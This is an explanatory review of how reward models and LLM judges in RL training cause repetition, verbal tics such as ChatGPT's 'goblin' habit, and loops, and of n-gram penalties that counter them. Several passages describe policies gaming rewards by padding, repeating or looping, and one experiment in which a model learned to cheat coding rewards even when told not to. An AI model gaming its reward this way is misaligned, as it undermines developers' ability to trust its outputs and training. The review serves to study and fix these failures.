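One study used a reward model biased towards lists and bold text to train policies with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. In the iterative version of DPO, the policy writes new answers in each round and the reward model ranks them. After one round with 20,000 pairs, the policy was about as biased as one trained with ordinary DPO on 60,000 pairs, and the bias kept growing. PPO also increased the bias more than ordinary DPO did. In both PPO and iterative DPO, the reward model keeps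 rewarding what the policy has just learned to write, so the bias can grow with each update.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured the share of answers that contained a list, but did not count the items or check whether any repeated an earlier one. Their study establishes an incentive to include a list, but does not test whether extra items increase the reward further. A bonus only for the presence of a list would give a policy no reason to add a twentieth item. If the reward model also prefers longer answers, each extra item can increase the reward, and restating an earlier item is easier than finding a new point.

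One of the researchers' remedies accounts for the number of list items. They trained a reward model to produce separate scores for quality and format, whose sum had to explain the preferences. The training pushed the correlation between the quality score and the number of list items towards zero, so that developers could use only the quality score. The preference for the list version fell from 92.5% to 54%, while accuracy on a standard set of chat comparisons stayed at about 98%. This should reduce the reward for extra items, whether new or repeated. But it would do nothing about repeated sentences in ordinary paragraphs, and the researchers did not train a policy against the corrected model.

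### A judge that rewarded repeated dialogue

An LLM judge may not penalise repetition, even when it is asked to look for particular qualities. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A copy of the same model compared each prediction with the person's real reply and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the reply.

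When the policy could reason before answering, its average reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2. But in blind comparisons with the real replies, human annotators never preferred its predictions, though they had preferred the untrained model's 36.5% of the time. The researchers found long, repetitive monologues and predictions that copied earlier turns of the conversation word for word. They attribute these partly to the judge's apparent preference for length, and report that such text worked less well on a stronger judge.

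The second criterion probably contributed. It rewards a prediction for including the information in the real reply and doesn't penalize extra text. A policy that can't predict what the person said can improve its chances by including more, and much of what people say next relates to what has just been said. Deducting points for anything in the prediction that is absent from the real reply would remove this incentive.

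The training rules may also have left loops unpenalised. When calculating advantages, Gandhi and colleagues excluded responses that reached the length limit, a common way to avoid penalising unfinished text. A loop that reached the limit was so neither rewarded nor penalised, while a repetitive monologue that ended before it could earn a high score. They don't report how often either happened.

### Story writing with scores and with comparisons

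*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a measure of repetition in story writing. It compares two ways of using an LLM judge to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short stories. Both start from a rubric, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot, believable characters and natural dialogue. Both use Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO, which omits the divisions by standard deviation and response length.

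In the first method, called Rubrics as Rewards, the judge reads one story with the full rubric and gives it a single score between 0 and 1. During training, this score rose steadily towards its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

In the second method, the judge is a frozen copy of the untrained model, and it compares stories instead of scoring them. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.

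The other change is a curriculum. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, until all 13 are in use. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally. At step 250, for example, character depth has a weight of 0.5, while following the prompt and plot coherence have 0.25 each. A story that beats six of the seven others on character depth and three of seven on each of the other two receives

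0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 = 0.64.

The researchers chose 100 steps because the overall quality of the policy's stories had peaked at around step 100 in an earlier test with single criteria. After that, overall quality declined even though the policy kept improving on the criterion it was trained on.

The table combines the repetition scores with win rates against the untrained model on FictionBench, a story-writing test judged by GPT-5.2.

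| Reward | Curriculum | Win rate | N-gram repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | – | – | 11.51 |
| rubric score | no | 57.5% | 13.58 |
| pairwise comparison | no | 69.6% | not reported |
| rubric score | yes | 55.7% | not reported |
| pairwise comparison | yes | 73.9% | 7.52 |

Training on rubric scores raised the repetition score by 18%, while training with comparisons and the curriculum together lowered it by 35%. Three professional annotators preferred the second method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, so the reduction in repetition did not lower overall quality.

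It's unclear whether the comparisons or the curriculum reduced the repetition. The comparisons mattered much more for story quality, since the curriculum without them did no better than ordinary rubric scores. The same may be true of repetition, but the two runs needed to check this have no repetition scores.

Comparisons could plausibly help reduce repetition. If a judge gives both a repetitive story and a varied one 0.9, the rewards don't favor either, but a judge that has to choose between them may pick the varied one. The average win rate in a group is also always one half, so the rewards can't all drift towards the maximum. Comparisons help only if the judge tends to choose the less repetitive story; otherwise, forcing a choice adds noise.

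Motwani and colleagues attribute the rise in repetition under rubric scores to judges' insensitivity to repeated wording, but they did not test this by giving the judge the same story with and without its repeats. The rubric may also be a cause. None of its 13 criteria mentions repetition (the closest are pacing, control of the prose and originality), so a judge could detect repeated phrases and still not deduct points for them.

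The increase may also have a cause other than how the judge scores repetition. Rubric scoring reduced the entropy of the policy's word choices to 73% of its initial level, compared with 93% under the other method. A policy that chooses among fewer words will tend to reuse them, even if repetition doesn't affect its reward. Most of the measured repetition was there before training, since the untrained model already scored 11.51.

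The score is hard to interpret. It comes from slop-score, a public tool for detecting overused wording, and the paper does not define it, so 13.58 can't be read as a rep-n of 13.58%. The paper also doesn't specify whether the score counts repeats within one story or across many. A policy can overuse a word across stories without looping. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, a policy trained on a reward model alone came to use "galactic" in almost every story. If slop-score pools the stories, such stock wording could account for some of the rise from 11.51 to 13.58.

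## Goblins in ChatGPT: a rewarded phrase that spread across models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how a reward helped spread a stock phrase through several versions of ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The individual responses didn't get stuck in loops, and a single "little goblin" was harmless.

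Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI wasn't especially worried at the time. It gives no starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how common the words were.

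The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which worked through a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation). The "Nerdy" prompt told the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent as in all other responses: (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

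The prompt's instruction to use playful language could explain some of this by itself. But the words had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught the model to adopt personalities.

### What the audit compared

OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine responses sampled during reinforcement learning. They compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

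This figure is a share of datasets, but some retellings present it as a share of response pairs. Suppose an audit covers four datasets. In three of them, responses with goblins score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 points higher on average than those without, and in the fourth they score 0.05 points lower. The difference is positive in 75% of the datasets, and that share would be the same if all three gains were 0.01. Within a dataset with a positive average, the goblin response might win 51% of the comparisons or 99%. OpenAI published neither the size of the gains nor the number of datasets.

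Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins just appeared more often in tasks with higher scores. But a response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the word's effect on the score. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the response again would isolate that effect.

A spurious correlation between "goblin" and higher scores is enough for training to make the word more common, as happened with the ellipses in Pang and colleagues' translations.

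OpenAI says these scores came from a "reward signal" but doesn't say what kind of model produced it. It may have been a reward model fitted to human preferences, an LLM judge asked how well each response suited the personality, or something else. So this may not be RLHF in the strict sense.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted shortly before OpenAI's explanation, collected guesses about the cause, including that a few human raters had really liked goblins. Human raters can have such an effect, according to *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). In that study, which imitated the collection of human feedback, participants systematically preferred versions of a text that included certain words. But OpenAI's account contains no evidence that raters favoured goblins.

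### From one personality to the others

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but the words also spread to responses written without that prompt. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both groups during training.

Two rates can rise by the same factor and still be far apart. If the share of responses mentioning goblins rises from 2% to 10% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it, both rates have grown fivefold, but the rate under the prompt is still a hundred times the rate without it. Training could produce this pattern by adding the same amount to the logit of "goblin" in every context, which would multiply the odds of the word by the same factor everywhere.

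OpenAI concludes that the wider habit probably came from the Nerdy training. The matching curves support that, though some other part of the training could have raised both curves. A run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

In released models, the growth in goblin mentions varied widely by personality. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* (2026) gives figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures compare different models in everyday use, so they don't contradict the training curves, but they suggest that the habit spread more readily to personalities resembling the one that had earned the reward.

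Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread with a goblin experiment. They trained small open models without a reward, using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example responses. Every example mentioned a goblin. They trained the models under one system prompt and then counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and others. In some runs, they first trained the model on goblins under its default prompt, which adds no instructions.

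| Goblin training | Rate under the second-stage prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| second-stage prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| default prompt, then second-stage prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Without the first stage of training, the habit appeared almost only under the prompt used to train it. With the first stage, the second stage raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences a model's behaviour under every prompt. The first stage moved the model's internal states under other prompts closer to the default, so what it learned in the second stage was less tied to one prompt.

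One of the prompts they tested was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When a model was taught to mention goblins only under that prompt, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common there than under other prompts, so a habit learned under a nerdy persona doesn't automatically spread. However, that model learned by imitation, and reinforcement learning may behave differently. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose reward it could earn by cheating. It learned to cheat in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others, including one that told it not to cheat. This result makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

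### Rollouts as training data for the next model

Amplification within a run ends when the run does. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can carry a habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

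In the fourth step, the word spreads beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, whether or not that token contributed to the example's high score, so it can reinforce "goblin" without any further reward for the word. If developers reuse the responses without the personality prompt, the new model learns the word as part of its ordinary style. OpenAI adds that reusing the responses in preference data can have a similar effect, since a reward model could then learn to favour the word too.

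Reusing rollouts can also weaken the KL penalty, because the next run's reference model has already learned from them. Suppose the original model would write "goblin" at a given point in a response with probability 0.0001. Raising that to 0.01 adds ln(100), or 4.6 nats, to the penalty for the word. If fine-tuning on old rollouts has already raised the starting probability to 0.001, the same policy adds only ln(10), or 2.3 nats. The penalty now also discourages removing the word, because that would move the policy away from its starting point.

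The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. The audit and training curves cover the first three. For the fourth, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples or report training a model without them, so the size of the effect in the fifth step is unknown.

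OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. But the habit persisted in GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

### The fixes and the missing origin

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training data containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees testing it in Codex easily noticed how often it mentioned goblins. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who liked the creatures.

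PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid" that left the root cause alone. That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which kept its learned tendency, but less so for the training changes, which address the cause OpenAI identified. Still, a word filter in training catches only the words somebody has noticed. If the next reward also favours playful writing, the policy may start overusing another image, much as Pang and colleagues suspected that banning one overused token would lead to another.

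Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing which word is spreading. While training a model under one prompt, they added a KL penalty for changes in its responses under the default prompt. When they taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the average rate of goblin mentions under other prompts was 39.4% without the penalty and 4.5% with it. The rate under the training prompt was slightly higher with the penalty, at 61.0% compared with 56.0%. Such a penalty might have confined the goblins to the Nerdy personality, but it wouldn't have removed them from it. It also wouldn't help much if the starting model had already learned the habit from reused rollouts.

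OpenAI published no measurements of how well the filtering and the reward change worked in later models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases.

A more basic objection is that OpenAI explains how the words spread but not why they first appeared. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a word that the policy already writes now and then. That leaves open why early rollouts mentioned goblins and why the Nerdy reward preferred them. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Readers of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* pointed out that "gremlin" is an old engineering term for an unexplained fault and that fantasy creatures are common in programmers' slang. This would make "goblin" and "gremlin" natural in a nerdy answer about software,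 but it doesn't explain why the model also mentioned pigeons.

### Unrelated posts, the same summary

Researchers at OpenAI had produced a much more extreme case six years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. To test how far they could optimise against the reward model, they trained policies on an early version of it with KL penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation people liked them less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people thought were worse.

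The paper includes an over-optimised policy's summaries of posts on topics as different as taking up gymnastics, a broken fridge and a roommate's rent. The summaries share much of their wording. All of the first eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", four contain the non-word "postponees", and most end with a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

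Stiennon and colleagues don't explain why the reward model scored this wording highly. Many of the posts complain about something and ask for advice, so a template for complaints would fit most of them. The reward model scored each summary separately, so the policy lost no reward by reusing the template. One stated purpose of the KL penalty was to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, but the penalty was too weak in this run. The models presented as the main result were much better. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time.

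### Measuring a phrase across responses

Within a single summary, rep-n does not detect even a template this long, as two of the summaries show. Without punctuation, the fridge summary has 32 words and the rent summary has 34. Neither repeats a three-word sequence, so if each word counts as one token, rep-3 is zero for both. But 16 of the 32 3-grams in the rent summary also occur in the fridge summary. Together, the two summaries have 62 3-grams, of which 46 are distinct, so their combined rep-3 is 1 − 46/62, or 0.26.

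Pooling responses works for a long template but not for a single word, because "the" also recurs in nearly every response. A word needs a baseline for comparison. Wu, Li and colleagues propose measuring response incidence, the share of comparable responses that contain a pattern p:

I(p) = (number of responses containing p) / (number of responses).

A developer can compare this share with an earlier model's on the same prompts, or with the share in similar human writing. The comparison has to account for length, because longer responses give any word more chances to appear. Wu, Li and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, which counts a response only if annotators judge the pattern unnecessary or inappropriate. If 100 of 10,000 responses mention frogs, and 90 of those answer questions about frogs, response incidence is 1% but the stricter measure is 0.1%.

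Detecting a rare habit takes many responses. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of small tests. In one, five GPT models were each asked ten times what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin. The post took this and similar results as evidence against an RLHF artefact, which one would expect to show up in such tests. But if a model mentions goblins in 1% of its responses, ten responses will contain none 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.90). It would take 299 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, saw the habit when it plotted creature words in its own traffic by model.

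Finding an overused word is even harder when nobody knows which word to look for. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses and then becomes 175% more common, as "goblin" did. In 100,000 responses from each model, the count would rise from 10 to about 28. That looks like a clear increase if the word was chosen in advance, but a developer who checked 50,000 equally rare words would expect more than a hundred to rise that much by chance. With a million responses from each model, the counts would be 100 and 275, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

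The sample also has to include the right system prompts. A test set without the Nerdy prompt would have missed two thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

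## N-gram penalties subtracted from the reward

Loops are easier to detect automatically than overused words like "goblin", because a program can find repeated text within a single response without being given the text in advance. Many developers therefore count the repeated n-grams in each rollout and subtract a penalty from its reward.

### A penalty for each repeated token

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, penalised individual tokens. Their algorithm works as follows:

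1. Start with an empty set of n-grams and a penalty of zero for every token.
2. Go through the response one token at a time and read the n-gram that begins there.
3. If the set already contains that n-gram, give each of its n tokens the penalty P.
4. Add the n-gram to the set and move on.

The table shows the algorithm running with n = 3 on "the answer is 4 so the answer is 4", with each word counted as one token.

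| Starting token | 3-gram | Seen before? | Tokens that get P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the answer is | no | – |
| 2 | answer is 4 | no | – |
| 3 | is 4 so | no | – |
| 4 | 4 so the | no | – |
| 5 | so the answer | no | – |
| 6 | the answer is | yes | 6, 7, 8 |
| 7 | answer is 4 | yes | 7, 8, 9 |

The last four tokens get the penalty, and the first statement of the answer is not penalized. Tokens 7 and 8 belong to two repeated 3-grams, but each is penalized only once because the algorithm sets the penalty to P rather than adding P for each repeat. With P = −0.05, the value Yeo and colleagues used, the sentence loses 0.20 points.

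Training used n = 40, so a 20-token sentence can appear twice without penalty. The algorithm still detects loops of short lines, because 40 consecutive tokens can cover several copies. A 10-token line must appear five times in a row, for a total of 50 tokens, before any 40-gram recurs. The penalty then applies to tokens as far back as the start of the second copy.

### Why a reward for length needed it

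Yeo and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to imitate long solutions from a larger model, then trained it on competition mathematics with PPO, using a rule to check the final answers. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew until many ran past the length limit, and accuracy fell. They then made the reward depend on length as well.

| Response | Very short | Just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
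| correct | 2 | 1 |
| wrong | −10 | 0 |

A response that reached the limit got −10. The researchers wanted the policy to be brief when it could solve a problem and to keep thinking when it couldn't. Between the two ends, the reward follows a cosine curve. For a wrong answer of length L, with the limit at L_max, it is

−5 · (1 + cos(πL / L_max)).

A wrong answer that fills a quarter of the available length gets −8.5, and one that fills three quarters gets −1.5. The longer answer scores 7 points higher whatever the extra tokens contain.

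With enough training, the policy lengthened its solutions to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. When they compared one run with the n-gram penalty to one without, the penalised policy wrote shorter solutions and did better on the benchmarks.

This reward was a rule, but a learned reward model that prefers long answers, like those Singhal and colleagues studied, creates a similar incentive.

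*AdaThink-Med* (2025) reports a much larger effect. It describes training Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions with a reward that adapts the length of the reasoning.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| standard GRPO | 56.72% | 410 |
| adaptive length, no repetition penalty | 13.26% | 1,024 |
| adaptive length, with repetition penalty | 55.59% | 64 |

Without the n-gram penalty, the policy looped until it used up its token budget. Qwen2.5 models trained the same way did not need the penalty, so the same incentive does not cause looping in every model. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trained another medical model, also added an n-gram penalty after its policy began earning length rewards by repeating phrases.

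In all three projects, the penalty offsets an incentive to repeat that another part of the reward creates. If developers can remove that incentive, as Clip and Delta do for step scores, they may not need to detect repetition.

### How far back the penalty reaches

In PPO, each token gets credit for later rewards, which are multiplied by a discount factor γ for every token in between. Yeo and colleagues used different discount factors for the two parts of their reward, usually 1 for the part based on correctness and length and 0.99 for the repetition penalty.

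For the first penalised token in a very long loop, the penalties then add up to

−0.05 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5.

A token 100 places before the loop loses only 1.8 points, and one 500 places before it loses 0.03. Without discounting, 7,000 penalised tokens would take 350 points from every earlier token, including the good working at the start.

Because the penalty is capped at 5 points, a loop could still raise the total reward. For example, stretching a wrong answer from a quarter to three quarters of the length limit earns 7 points. Text of the same length that doesn't repeat would earn more. Yeo and colleagues found during training that when accuracy was low, the length reward encouraged more repetition and they needed a stronger penalty, so a fixed penalty may be too weak early in training and too strong later.

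They also compared discounts for the penalty, keeping the other discount at 1. TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro are tests of science and general knowledge.

| Discount on the penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before reinforcement learning) | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

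They conclude that a lower discount factor enforces the penalty better, but scores were best overall at 0.999, and 0.99 beat no discounting on only one of the four tests. Discounting the correctness reward was harmful. With both discount factors at 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, below its starting point, and the policy abandoned approaches too quickly. The researchers suspect that early steps towards a correct answer no longer got enough credit.

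### A penalty for the whole response

Standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't direct a penalty at particular tokens. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, used GRPO and subtracted one amount from the reward for the whole response. Their method trains models to reason briefly. It records the shortest correct solution so far to each problem and gives a bonus to correct solutions that are shorter still. In one experiment they added a repetition penalty, making the reward

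correctness + length reward − w · (tokens in repeated 3-grams / all tokens).

For "the answer is 4 so the answer is 4", the share is 4/9 if only the later copies count, as in Yeo and colleagues' algorithm. The paper leaves open whether the first copies count too, which would make the share 8/9. Both figures are well above the sentence's rep-3 of 0.29, because a single repeated 3-gram adds three tokens to the count.

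Huang and colleagues set w to 1.0 and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 83.65% (2,066 tokens) | 79.15% (6,449) | 29.38% (14,615) |
| HAPO | 79.08% (661) | 81.05% (2,978) | 26.56% (8,171) |
| HAPO with repetition penalty | 73.57% (404) | 73.05% (2,782) | 17.71% (6,996) |

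The penalty made responses shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5.5, 8 and 9 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong and suggest a larger n and a smaller weight, but they tested neither.

Their set-up offers a more specific explanation. They designed the length reward to score every correct response above every wrong one, with correct responses earning at least 0.3 at any length and wrong ones earning at most 0. Subtracting the repetition penalty can reverse this order. A long correct solution with 40% of its tokens in repeated 3-grams scores −0.1, while a short wrong answer with 5% scores −0.05. Mathematical solutions often restate expressions, so correct working could easily incur a large penalty.

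A smaller weight would make such reversals rarer, but it might not otherwise weaken the penalty. Huang and colleagues sampled only two responses per problem. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group of two, the better response gets a fixed positive advantage and the worse one an equal negative advantage, however close their rewards are. Suppose both responses are correct and equally long, with repeated shares of 10% and 11%. The update then favours the first as strongly as it would favour a right answer over a wrong one, and reducing w from 1.0 to 0.1 doesn't change this. A larger n could remove the difference by making both shares zero.

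Some of the loss may also be noise. In the same study, halving the weight of the length reward lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing that reward raised it by 3.8. The repetition penalty lowered the average by 7.5 points, which is harder to attribute to noise.

Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves, presumably because the policy then learns where it went wrong. *DeLoop* (2026) made a similar comparison with agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, using Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO. Penalising every looping action cut the share of runs with loops to 15.0%, compared with 47.3% under a single reward for the whole run. These loops consist of repeated actions rather than repeated text, but the result also supports applying the penalty where the repetition occurs.

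### Penalties on top of learned rewards

Most of the tests above used rule-based rewards. *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback* (Ahn, Byun and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) added a repetition penalty to a learned reward while training a model to write one-sentence descriptions of sounds. The reward came from CLAP, which scores how well a sentence matches a recording. CLAP learned from recordings paired with text, not from human preferences, so this was not strictly RLHF.

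Rewards of this kind can favour important words so strongly that a policy keeps repeating them. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted

0.1 · (number of words − number of distinct words).

This is an n-gram penalty with n = 1. The paper quotes the caption "A musical instrument is playing a musical instrument in the background", which came from a policy trained on a different reward that measured overlap with human captions. Three of the caption's 11 words are repeats, so it would lose 0.3 points.

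The table gives their results on AudioCaps, a set of everyday recordings. The first column is the rate of fluency errors, and the second measures how closely the captions match human ones in meaning.

| Reward | Fluency errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP alone | 0.832 | 0.477 |
| CLAP with repetition penalty | 0.083 | 0.555 |
| LLM judge alone | 0.253 | 0.520 |
| CLAP with penalty, plus LLM judge | 0.026 | 0.560 |

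The penalised reward produced captions that were more fluent and closer in meaning. Ahn and colleagues attribute the improvement to the penalty, but their penalised reward also set every negative value to zero. They don't say whether the plain CLAP reward did this too, and they report no direct measure of repetition.

Counting single words is reasonable for a caption of about ten words. It would be a poor choice for long answers, because every "the" after the first lowers the reward by 0.1 points. A 300-word answer with 150 distinct words would lose 15 points even if it contained no loops.

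*Information Dense Question Answering for RLHF*, a Stanford University student project by Bhateja, used a reward model trained on human preferences and tested less direct measures instead of an n-gram penalty. One variant added a bonus for differences between the model's token predictions at different points in the response, to discourage repetition. Compared with standard RLHF, this variant raised rep-3 from 0.24% to 0.56% with Llama-7B but lowered it from 2.3% to 1.0% with the smaller Pythia-1B.

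The Llama rates are too low to matter much in practice. Pythia's responses had collapsed into repeated characters by epoch 100, but Bhateja measured repetition at epoch 50, so the project doesn't show whether the bonus would have prevented the collapse.

An earlier method made the absence of repetition the whole reward. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, defined the diversity of a text as

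(1 − rep-2) · (1 − rep-3) · (1 − rep-4).

One measure of diversity is the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences in a text. For "the answer is 4 so the answer is 4", this is 0.625 × 0.714 × 0.833, or 0.37. A text with no repeated pair of words scores 1. Researchers sampled text from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, and sorted it into eight groups by this score. They put a marker naming the group before each text and trained the model to imitate the texts. At test time, they gave the model the marker for the most diverse group.

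Under greedy decoding, rep-3 fell from 65.2% to 30.6%, and the average human rating of overall quality rose from 1.96 to 2.77. A competing method that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens did better on its own, with a rep-3 of 13.4% and a rating of 3.00. Combining the two methods gave a rep-3 of 12.1% and a rating of 3.87.

Lu and colleagues show that policies can learn from a reward based on n-grams. In their experiments, however, GPT-2 only continued Wikipedia articles, and no other reward encouraged repetition. In RLHF, the reward model may give repetition loops higher scores, which the penalty would have to offset.

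### Choosing n and the weight

With a small n, the penalty applies to short repeats, including harmless ones. Raising n exempts short repeats but makes the penalty easier to evade. The table shows the results of applying Yeo and colleagues' algorithm to three invented 400-token responses, whose only repetition is what the table lists.

| Repetition in the response | Tokens penalised, n = 3 | Tokens penalised, n = 40 |
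|---|---|---|
| an 8-token equation that appears in six places | 40 (10%) | 0 |
| a 20-token sentence ten times in a row | 180 (45%) | 180 (45%) |
| the same ten sentences, each with a new number | 171 (43%) | 0 |

Both settings penalize the exact loop, but only the smaller n penalizes the equation, which is ordinary mathematical working. The larger n misses the loop in the last case entirely, because every run of 40 tokens contains a number that hasn't appeared before. A policy could produce such a loop just by numbering the items in a list.

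Developers can also keep n small and set a threshold. *SimPOTrans* (2026), a method for translating speech as it arrives, compares each piece of output with the one before and penalises only n-gram overlap above 0.65. An overlap of 0.60 is not penalised, while 0.75 counts as 0.10. *Gazal-R1* likewise applies its penalty only above a threshold. By contrast, *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), a system for detecting forged images and text, subtracts rep-3 from the reward without a threshold. This slightly lowers the reward even for ordinary prose, and each further repeated phrase lowers it more.

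Microsoft used a more tolerant rule for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. As the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes, the rule counts only 5-grams that occur more than five times. The penalty is the larger of two ratios:

- the share of 5-grams that occur more than five times
- the highest count of any such 5-gram, divided by a fifth of the number of words.

A five-word phrase repeated throughout a response gets a penalty of about 1. A single repeated word gets about 5, because nearly every 5-gram is the same. The final reward weights this penalty by 1/13 and accuracy by 8/13. Before the penalty, a correct, properly finished answer earns at least 4/13 and a wrong one at most −4/13. A correct, finished answer made almost entirely of one repeated word would lose about 5/13, which leaves it at about −1/13 or higher. So unlike the penalty in HAPO, this one can't push a correct, finished answer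 below a wrong one.

The penalty may also have been too weak to change much. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning-plus looped about as often as the model did before reinforcement learning. But Microsoft selected a checkpoint after only 90 training steps, and looping might have increased without the penalty.

A penalty based on the share of repeated tokens shrinks as the response gets longer. In a response of 400 tokens, 180 repeated tokens make up 45%, but if the policy adds 7,600 tokens of varied text, they make up only about 2%. A policy rewarded for length could therefore avoid most of the penalty for a loop by writing a very long response. A penalty on each repeated token doesn't have this weakness. As a compromise, *ReasonXL* (2026), a project on reasoning in European languages, divides the total penalty by the square root of the length, so a loop of fixed size counts half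 as much in a response four times as long.

*MiroMind-M1* (2025) also accounts for position. Its repetition score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the earlier the repetition starts, so a response that loops from the first paragraph loses more reward than one that finishes its work and then loops. Training a 7-billion-parameter model was steadier with the repetition penalty than without it. *MiroMind-M1* also notes that projects often drop the KL penalty to encourage long reasoning, which leaves the policy freer to drift into repetitive text.

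### Repetition that belongs in the answer

Some text has to repeat, such as calls to the same function in a program, symbols carried from one line of an equation to the next, or a chorus that an essay on a song may quote twice. Yeo and colleagues' algorithm and the penalty in HAPO don't exempt this repetition, so a policy can avoid the penalty by skipping steps, renaming variables unnecessarily or quoting less accurately.

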